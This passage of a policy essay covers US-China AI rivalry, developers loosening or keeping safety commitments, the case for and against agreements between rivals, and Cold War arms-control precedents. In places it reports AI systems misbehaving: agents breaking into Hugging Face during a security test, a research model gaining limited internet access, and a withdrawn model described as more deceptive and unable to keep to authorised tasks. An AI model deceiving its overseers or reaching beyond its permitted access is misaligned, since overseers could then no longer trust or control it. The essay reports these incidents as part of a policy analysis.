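Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025, and NBC News reported soon afterwards that China was starting to talk about it. The proposed export controls weaken the argument based on the absence of technology controls, although they are much milder than anything governments imposed on nuclear weapons. Publishing weights is a sensible way for a company that is behind to win customers, so Chinese companies might stop if they took the lead.

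Wu's remarks show that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, as several American companies do. They do not, however, show that the Communist Party has decided to get it first regardless of expense or risk. The public record contains nothing like the $200 billion crash programme in RAND's Two Moonshots game. A secret programme would not appear there, but one on that scale would need chips that China has trouble getting and data centres that satellites can see.

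China is probably competing hard to build good AI but not, or not yet, racing to superintelligence. The United States is racing towards it inconsistently. Its president talks about winning, but if the government believed the first superintelligence would determine who ruled the world, it would not have let China buy H200 chips.

Some people who warn about China would profit from a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. That is a reason to check the industry's claims, though it does not make them false. The warnings could also be self-fulfilling, since China may feel it has to race if it is convinced the United States is racing.

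### Signs that competition has lowered safety

The clearest evidence that competition affects safety is in developers' own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. Under the clause, OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing the rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

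A state in a trust dilemma reasons in much the same way. The clause is less reckless than it may sound, but once one developer has released a dangerous system, each of the others can argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. If they all relax their rules for that reason, their combined contribution may not be small.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. One reason it gave was that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on. This is probably the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment and giving competition as a reason.

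A change to a written policy does not show that any model became more dangerous. These policies also keep changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 clause is better evidence of how the company viewed its rivals then than of what it would do now.

K3 is a more concrete example of weak safeguards. In the British and American tests, nothing stopped the model from developing ways to exploit software flaws or from attempting the network attack, which it completed in one of ten attempts. Moonshot can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The Decoder quotes the British institute's warning that open models with growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Competition may have encouraged Moonshot to release K3 quickly and openly. But the tests don't show why its safeguards were weak, and a company with no rivals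 could also have neglected them.

The same difficulty arises with governments. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of the federal employees working on AI, including some who worked on safety, according to a report that Rendall and colleagues cite. This presumably made it harder for the government to judge what AI companies were doing. But the dismissals were part of a drive to shrink the whole federal workforce and had little to do with China.

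### Signs that developers still hold back

Developers have also delayed their own work for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. A similar break-in could easily have affected a company or government in another country. The following month, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

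According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It must also review a model before staff can use it and again before the public can. OpenAI says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

The company also gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks people had authorised.

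OpenAI's September pause is evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader will be most reckless when a rival is close behind, yet OpenAI stopped work while Anthropic was roughly level with it. But stopping delayed OpenAI only a little. The pause lasted eleven days, less than a tenth of a four-month lead over China, and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1, on the market in November. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful, because a model that escapes or deceives its users is bad for business. The pause doesn't show how the company would act if safety required it to wait six months, or if most of the danger fell on other people.

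The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers more of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

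If all six companies do this, none loses ground to the others by doing it. No Chinese company signed, so the American government apparently thought its companies could accept these duties without losing to China. But the commitments are voluntary, and hiring an auditor is much cheaper than delaying a model. It is too early to say whether the auditors can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

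### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states

Most of this evidence can be explained equally well by competition between countries or by competition between companies in the same country. OpenAI's 2025 clause refers to "another frontier AI developer", which could be a company in Beijing or another in San Francisco. A developer that hurries usually has both foreign and domestic rivals, and it has little reason to say which ones it is worried about.

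Companies can also use the rivalry between states against their own competitors. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter export controls because Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. If China is dangerous, such controls protect the United States. They also protect Anthropic from the Chinese model K3, which cost 40% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a popular comparison. Anthropic could therefore benefit commercially from warning about the danger, even if it is entirely sincere.

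Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, made a similar point about the whole industry. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes him as saying that American AI companies are "clearly worried" and that their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open-weight models. Mozilla promotes open software, so it has an interest in this argument too.

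Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November 2026, and Epoch AI found them roughly tied. The best Chinese models are months behind. If developers cut corners mainly when a rival is close, each of these American companies is under more pressure from the other, from day to day, than from any Chinese developer, and both would probably still be hurrying if China had no AI industry.

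The effect of rivalry between states is clearer when a government considers a rule that would bind all its own companies. Such a rule would give neither OpenAI nor Anthropic an advantage over the other, so their fear of each other is no reason to oppose it. The fear of foreign competitors remains, and Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, appeal to it. The accord suggests that some safety measures are possible despite this fear, but the fear may well rule out expensive ones.

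It matters which explanation is right because the remedies are different. Congress could stop American companies from undercutting one another on safety without China's agreement, but only some understanding with China could address the fear that American rules would hand the lead to Beijing. If rivalry between companies causes most of the harm to safety, domestic law could bring much of the improvement, and the government would have no good reason to wait for China to agree.

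### A discovery that a rival could not assess

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This cryptography relies on problems too hard for any computer to solve in a useful time, and a weakness is a way to solve one faster. The companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and they told the American government before they told the public.

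The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. It says that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government networks and spies on foreign ones, had told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up the same change.

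A Chinese official briefing the leadership on the discovery could be fairly sure that it was real. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The official could also narrow down the possibilities, since the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks use online.

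Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that any sufficiently capable model could find them. China could therefore set its own best models to look for them. Knowing that there is something to find makes a search much more attractive, so by announcing their discoveries, the companies may have shortened the time before others find the weaknesses too.

But the official could not say which Chinese systems were at risk, whether an attack would take an hour or a year of computing, or how long the American government had known. The NSA's warning shows that the government knew at least three days before the announcement, but it might have known for months. During that time it could have been fixing its own networks, reading other countries' messages, or both. The assurance that there was no immediate threat to the public does not rule out a threat to foreign ministries.

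The announcement is weak evidence that the United States did not intend to exploit the weaknesses. A government that wanted to exploit them would prefer its targets not to know about them, and the announcement gave every target a reason to replace its defences. But the United States could not have hurried its own networks onto new standards without other countries noticing, so it might have had to accept publicity whatever its intentions were.

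Even the advice to adopt the newer standards might make Chinese officials wonder whether the Americans were recommending encryption they expected to be able to break. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a new attack, found by one of its models, on some problems in lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind the main new standards. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break those standards but expects it to improve.

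That suspicion would be easier to answer than the others, because Anthropic published the lattice work in full, with computer-checked proofs. Chinese mathematicians can read it and judge for themselves how serious it is. For the weaknesses announced on 5 December, they have only the word of two American companies and two allied governments. There were good reasons to withhold the details, since publishing them might have helped criminals, but this left China to guess how serious the weaknesses were, and a cautious government usually overestimates.

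The usual measures of the gap would have missed the discovery, because analysts compare released models and American companies found these weaknesses with unreleased ones. A Chinese official could have read in the summer that K3 had nearly caught up with the American frontier, then learned in December that American companies could find flaws in the world's cryptography. The official would be right to wonder what else the companies had found, but for now could do little except ask Washington and decide whether to believe the answer.

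## The arguments for and against agreeing with a rival

A government that can only ask its rival about a dangerous discovery, and then decide whether to believe the answer, might want a firmer arrangement. In September 2026 political leaders and AI executives argued in public about whether it should have one. On the 12th Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The next day President Trump rejected the idea, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He wanted to keep America's lead over China, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

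President Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

The two sides are often arguing about different things, because an "agreement" can mean anything from a telephone line between governments to a limit on the size of models. Several strong objections to a limit carry little weight against a telephone line.

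### Reasons to agree

Some accidents would spread beyond the country where they began. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so every state has a reason to share methods of keeping control with its rivals. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

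A sceptic can accept all this and still see no need to negotiate, since a country can publish its safety methods without asking for anything in return. Rendall and colleagues themselves recommend doing so. An agreement matters more when the danger comes from developers rushing than when they don't know how to work safely, because publishing a method won't change the behaviour of a developer that already knows it and thinks it takes too long. If several developers each judge for themselves whether a step is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

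The argument also will not persuade someone who doubts the danger. Trump told reporters that people were warning about "things that won't happen". If he is right, the United States shares no interest with China in preventing them.

Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that talks with China show Americans where it is going with AI, how it is getting there, and what has worked or failed. Without talks, she said, the United States would find it harder to understand where China is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her remarks, which she made at an event in San Francisco in July. Her argument doesn't depend on trusting China or believing in superintelligence.

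Chinese officials can read Chu's argument too. If they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will say as little as possible or mislead them. They can also learn about American weaknesses at the same meetings. The argument is still a good answer to anyone who thinks that talking is a favour to Beijing, because even guarded officials reveal something by the questions they ask. But it supports talks better than agreements, since a government could learn all it wanted without signing anything.

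Other advocates hope that modest measures will grow into a system. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, made this case in a July 2026 report on extreme AI risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sets out the plan. Governments would agree on a short list of catastrophic risks and on which models are powerful enough to need scrutiny. Developers would test those models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours. Aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical rules and added to them later.

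The precedents are weaker than they look, because a developer that reports how its model escaped might show a rival what the model can do, whereas an airline's crash report does not help a foreign air force. Governments may therefore take the first few steps and stop when the next one would mean giving up an advantage. They would still have a list, a test and a reporting rule, which are worth having on their own.

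### Whether a selfish state should race

People who want the United States to race to AGI usually appeal to its national interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even a purely self-interested state should not race. For much of the paper they grant their opponents' main assumptions, including that AGI could be built soon and would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

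They describe five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An AGI with the wrong goals could take over, whoever controls an obedient AGI could seize power, or a preventive war could break out. The other two are slower. A series of smaller shocks could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over control because anyone who refused would lose business to those who didn't. Solving the alignment problem would prevent only the first of these five. Preventing the rest depends partly on laws, diplomacy and institutions, which nobody can speed up at will.

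A race would also weaken safety research. Much of that research consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. That might require a lead of many steps, which is hard to keep. A rival could steal the leading model, train its own model on that model's answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a long lead anyway, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

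They turn each stage of the argument into payoffs for one state. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What advocates of racing assume | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
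| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and end with those of a trust dilemma. The dangers of a race and the doubts about the prize do not produce this change on their own. With both included, if a state's rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back only when they add the gains from cooperation. They make a good case that an effective agreement would be better than a race, but a weaker case that a state should hold back without an agreement.

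They have two answers to this. First, a state that races gives its rival a reason to race, so the two choices are not independent. That matters a great deal if China is not yet racing to superintelligence, as the evidence so far suggests. Second, extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and a state would do better to hold back even if its rival did not. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, so the paper offers little to persuade a government that believes this about China.

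### Objections to limits on development

The most common objection is that limits would give up America's lead. Trump holds this view. He accepts that some regulation is needed, without saying what kind, but thinks winning would help to deal with the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues at greater length in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that Americans will be richer and safer if the United States and its allies lead in AI. Jewish World Review describes his concern that heavy-handed rules could let China gain ground.

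Both men are talking mainly about rules that the United States would impose on its own companies. The usual reply is that an agreement answers the objection, because it would limit China too. But a shared limit would still hurt the leader more. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both countries agree to limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model. The Americans would reach the limit first, and the Chinese would catch up six months later. The United States would still have far more chips for running its models, but it would have lost its lead in training them.

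Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on computing power would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. The country with the better researchers could therefore stay ahead. But the limit would also be less useful for safety, since models would become more dangerous without exceeding it. The more an agreement holds back development, the more of its lead the United States would have to give up. An American president would accept that only out of a serious fear of catastrophe, or in exchange for something else.

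A subtler objection is that a lead makes safety possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in June 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could pause for some months during an intelligence explosion to work on alignment and still finish first. It could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. A country with a rival close behind would not have time to pause.

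Rendall and colleagues reply that a great deal would have to go right. China would have to let the United States pull ahead without attacking. It would then have to submit to American terms, or the United States would have to defeat it with bearable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration would.

Racing for the lead also reduces the time available for safety research. Suppose researchers could study each of the next three generations of models for a year. If a race cuts that to six months per generation, they lose 18 months in total. A country that gains a six-month lead from the race and uses all of it for safety recovers only a third of that time.

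The best point in Aschenbrenner's favour, however, is that researchers may learn more about controlling a superintelligence from one month with a model close to that level than from a year with a much weaker one, and that a strong model could do some of the research itself. But that month helps only if the leader pauses development to do the research, and OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 do not show that a leader would pause for months.

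The argument has also lost some of its natural supporters among the companies that hold the lead. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now back a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Trump and his allies call their concerns overblown or self-serving. A slowdown could protect the leading companies from newcomers, but it would also cost them revenue from models they could otherwise have sold.

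Limits would also delay the benefits of AI. If AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, some people would die or stay poor because of the delay. Most proposals therefore treat limits as temporary, but they seldom explain how the limits would end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most instead cover what happens when one state wants to leave.

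Finke recommends that the parties accept limits for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at the start. By the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely continue. A set end date with no other conditions would be easy to check, but developers would spend the period preparing to speed up development as soon as it arrived. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. They might care more than the panel about unemployment, for example, or be willing to take a greater risk.

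A state could leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period in case a country outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so the members would need to be free to respond by then. The clause would help persuade nervous governments to join. But the American lead over China may be little longer than the notice period, and a member that prepared quietly before giving notice might take the lead before the others could react.

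Zuckerberg's essay raises another objection, that a few institutions could end up controlling superintelligence. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he contrasts his own vision with one in which only some people, businesses or countries have access. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could concentrate control in this way. If the two governments capped AI capabilities just above those of their own best models, or decided who else could buy the chips, they could present a shared monopoly as a safety measure. GCSP notes that India and many poorer countries judge AI rules largely by who gets to use frontier models.

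Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute answered Zuckerberg by calling on governments to bring about a pause before it is too late, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The newspaper also notes that Meta has long favoured open models and has struggled to keep up with rivals that keep theirs closed. Meta would therefore gain from wide access, just as the leaders might gain from a slowdown. A better answer to Zuckerberg is that a race could concentrate power even more than an agreement would. If the winner gained a decisive advantage, one country would hold power that an agreement might have left to two. The Strategic Foresight Group would reduce the danger of an agreement concentrating power by applying its rules only to the most powerful models and only to catastrophic risks, leaving everybody else free to build and use AI.

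### Objections to any agreement

None of these objections gives a government much reason to refuse a hotline, a shared test or a rule about reporting accidents. Opponents of those measures have to argue that China would cheat, that it would gain more than it gave, or that weak agreements do harm.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give perhaps the most careful account of why cheating would be hard to prevent. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because of two features. Its military and civilian forms look alike, so a state can disguise one as the other. It is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who looked closely enough to catch a cheat would also learn many secrets.

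Space systems and cyber tools also have both features, but many technologies lack at least one. Inspectors can usually tell a warship from a cargo ship. Civilian and military nuclear work can look similar, but it takes place in a few special facilities. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, whereas one who examined a frontier model's training data, algorithms and uses might learn about the country's weapons, intelligence services and most valuable companies. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would not work.

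Their argument is strongest against an agreement that allows civilian AI and restricts military AI. A ceiling on computing would apply to every large model, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to distinguish civilian from military AI. They would still have to confirm how much computing a developer had used without learning its secrets, and whether they could do that is a technical question. The dead zone matters even less for a promise to report accidents, because the state receiving a report does not have to inspect anything.

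Vaynman and Volpe think governments should keep trying. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by giving it separate hardware, a watermark or its own safety procedures. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, or because they would otherwise lose access to large markets. But a state hiding a weapon could leave off the watermark, so the cartel would do more to prevent honest mistakes than to expose deception. Zuckerberg's complaint about a few powers keeping control would also apply.

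Openness carries risks even without a treaty. Kreps, who favours it, admits it creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that publishes its progress is at a disadvantage if its rival does not. She thinks China might see secrecy as a way to get ahead. Mueller warns that sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. A government could also agree to talks mainly to delay new export controls while its companies catch up.

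These are good reasons to begin with exchanges that would do little harm if the other side were insincere. China would probably gain some knowledge from an American method for testing whether a model can be tricked into helping a terrorist, but American cities would also be safer if Chinese developers used the test. The United States could guard against delay by keeping its export controls in place during the talks. Kreps herself suggests that states could open up gradually, in steps that each side could check before taking the next.

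The last objection applies most strongly to the weakest agreements. Two governments could announce that people must always control AI, mean different things by it, and change nothing. Legislators might then think the governments had dealt with the problem. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger with alignment, where early success could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have made people complacent about nuclear weapons.

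A vague promise does this kind of harm only if people relax because of it. Governments can make that less likely by making promises that others can see them break. Nobody can say exactly when a state broke a promise to keep AI under human control, but if it had promised to report an escaped model within 72 hours and another country found the model after a week with no report, the breach would be clear.

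Many sceptics of arms control accept measures of this kind. Mueller wants the United States and China to look for common interests in reducing the risks of AI, partly because this would make the present situation easier for both to live with. He also thinks it is a mistake to predict enormous technological change while assuming that the two countries will stay as hostile to each other as they are now.

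### Where the disagreements lie

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to move the argument beyond the choice between speed and safety. They think people will enjoy the benefits of AI only if they keep a meaningful say in a world they share with it, and if relations between rival powers are stable enough to let them build such a world. These conditions depend on each other. Worrying only about China may mean neglecting the dangers of AI itself, but a plan that considers only those dangers may be one that frightened governments would never accept.

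The report also claims that the two countries share an interest in avoiding futures in which they could no longer determine their own course, a point Yuan (2026) highlights when introducing a Chinese translation at Fudan University in Shanghai. An escaped superintelligence would take that ability from both. But China would see American dominance as taking it from China, and Americans would see Chinese dominance as taking it from them. The shared interest is real, but each government could still cite it as a reason to race.

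People who disagree about whether rivals should make agreements often disagree about something more basic. Trump doubts that the dangers are real, so better evidence of danger might change his mind, but better inspections would not. Aschenbrenner accepted the danger and thought an American lead was the best protection against it. Vaynman and Volpe see the benefits of restraint but do not think anyone could verify it. They also assume the great powers will reach each milestone at about the same time, so they worry less than Aschenbrenner about who gets there first. Zuckerberg's main concern is who will have access to superintelligence, a question that would remain even if everyone agreed about the rest.

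Some of the disagreement is moral. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, says that national leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but that AI also gives them a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone anywhere. She argues that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe rules some strategies out, and that leaders may put their own country first only among the strategies that remain, rather than simply balancing the two duties. A leader who accepted this could compete hard for customers and military advantage but could not risk everyone's survival to stay ahead. Leaders who agreed with Cibralic about how likely a catastrophe is might still take that risk if they rejected her moral view.

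### What researchers and the public think

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and others ran the largest survey of AI researchers to date, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They broadly agreed that research into reducing the risks should have a higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

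That pattern fits shared safety research better than a ceiling on development. But these researchers answered three years ago, which is a long time in AI, and some may have changed their minds. Their expertise in machine learning also doesn't qualify them to judge whether China would keep a treaty.

The public is more willing to slow down, at least in the United States and Britain. Finke finds it plausible that people in both countries support limits, but notes that there is little data from most others. Finke cites a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of about 2,400 American adults, in which roughly half said they would support a pause on some AI research and a quarter said they would oppose it. In a YouGov poll of about 2,300 British adults in January 2025, around 60% favoured a law against developing AI that is smarter than people.

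Neither result shows how people would feel about an agreement with China. Someone might support a pause because they assume every country would join, but oppose one that Beijing might break. Someone else might oppose a pause by American companies alone but accept one that also bound their Chinese competitors. A useful poll would ask about each case separately.

There is less evidence from China, and it concerns a different question. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This suggests that a halt would be less popular in China. It is weak evidence about support for safety rules, since people who like a technology may also want it to be safe. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population.

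Some Chinese and Western scientists have taken a common position. In 2023 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Finke notes that the signatories included leading figures from both the United States and China. In March 2024 a smaller group met in Beijing and made a more detailed proposal. It set out red lines that no AI should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. The group included the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and China's Andrew Yao.

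Such statements show that experts in the two countries can describe the danger in the same words, which would be a useful start for negotiators. They are weaker evidence of what most scientists think, since people choose whether to sign. The signatories also cannot commit their governments to anything.

### How far official risk lists overlap

GCSP finds from official documents that the major powers share four concerns about AI. It could make cyberattacks on critical infrastructure much worse, help terrorists make biological or chemical weapons, manipulate people on a large scale, or act in ways that its operators can't predict or control. GCSP calls this last concern, loss of control, the most debated and the hardest to define.

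Officials have also begun to set similar thresholds for which models need special attention. South Korea uses about 10²⁶ calculations in training as a reference point, along with other criteria. A framework from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a special tier for models near that scale. So does a draft American bill that two members of Congress from different parties released in June 2026. From January 2027, New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reports.

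But these documents differ in standing. The Chinese list comes from a national standards body, while much of the American material comes from individual states or from a bill that Congress has not passed. The federal government's own step is an executive order, signed by Trump in June, that asks developers to give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order is voluntary, rejects any licensing system, and concentrates on cybersecurity. The two national governments' concerns therefore overlap most clearly on hacking and on keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and least clearly on loss of control, the danger that most justifies an agreement between rivals.

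Even a perfect overlap in the risks that governments list would not be enough to predict what they would do. China and the United States could both list cyberattacks as a grave risk while each thinks mainly of attacks by the other. Two governments can also fear the same accident but disagree about who should pay to prevent it.

Public opinion is an uncertain guide to what leaders will do, for similar reasons. Americans of both parties have become alarmed about the land, water and electricity that data centres use, and many politicians on both sides now avoid being associated with data centres, but Superville and Tang report that Trump has continued to support them. A majority that mildly prefers caution may matter less to a president than a few companies that care intensely, or than a briefing about China. Chinese leaders face no competitive national elections, though they do pay attention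 to public anger.

Opinion can also change quickly after a disaster, in ways no one would have predicted from earlier surveys. Garekar thinks significant American legislation and global cooperation are both unlikely until there is a major incident.

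## What earlier safety cooperation between rivals shows

Five attempts at cooperation between rivals suggest that whether rivals reach an agreement depends more on what they are trying to agree on than on how frightened they are. Cold War history gives some support to the idea that governments cooperate only after a major incident. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. But the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were a far greater shock, and the negotiations that followed them failed.

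### A plan to control atomic energy

In early 1946 a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for the US State Department (described in detail in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The group thought inspections alone would not stop states from building bombs, so it proposed that a United Nations agency should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The agency would also do its own research because, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the planners feared that an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The agency's plants would be spread among several countries, so that no single country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

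President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch made it harsher. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the original plan left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two cards, their secrecy about their uranium and about their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

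The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. The Americans would destroy their bombs within three months, and each country would punish its own violators. Each side was therefore asking the other to take the first serious risk.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

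The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Soviet public positions revealed little about Stalin's intentions. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. Within a month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, while his bomb programme continued.

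American support was also weak. Many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to find a secret Soviet bomb project would also have shown the Americans much else that Stalin wanted to hide. Vaynman and Volpe see the same problem in AI.

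### A direct line to Moscow

An American task force recommended a hotline in 1961, but neither the military nor the State Department approved it, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*. In July 1962 the Soviet Union proposed better communication between leaders, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that after the Cuban missile crisis the Americans offered a set of small measures that both sides could adopt one at a time. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963.

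The hotline between Washington and Moscow revealed nothing about either side's weapons. Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that sending text instead of speech gave leaders time to read carefully, without relying on a hurried interpreter. Each government wrote in its own language. Operators tested the line every day, so either side would soon have known if the other had let it lapse.

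The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline almost two dozen times during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, partly so that the Americans could explain what their fleet was doing in the Mediterranean. Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war, but the two governments agreed to improve it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, which suggests that both found it useful.

A hotline helps only if both sides answer it. The United States and China opened one between their leaders in 1998, but when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior officials in Beijing. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI incident channel, which was on the two countries' agenda in 2026, could fail in the same way. Daily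 tests and named duty officers would help only if Beijing did not treat answering as a favour.

### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* hit Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. William D. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each, because naval staffs treated the matter as practical and kept it away from political attention.

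The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required US and Soviet captains to keep clear of each other's ships, not to aim weapons at them in mock attacks, and to give warning of dangerous exercises. It did not limit how many ships either navy could have. A captain who broke the rules also put his own ship at risk, and the other crew could see the violation without an inspector having to go aboard.

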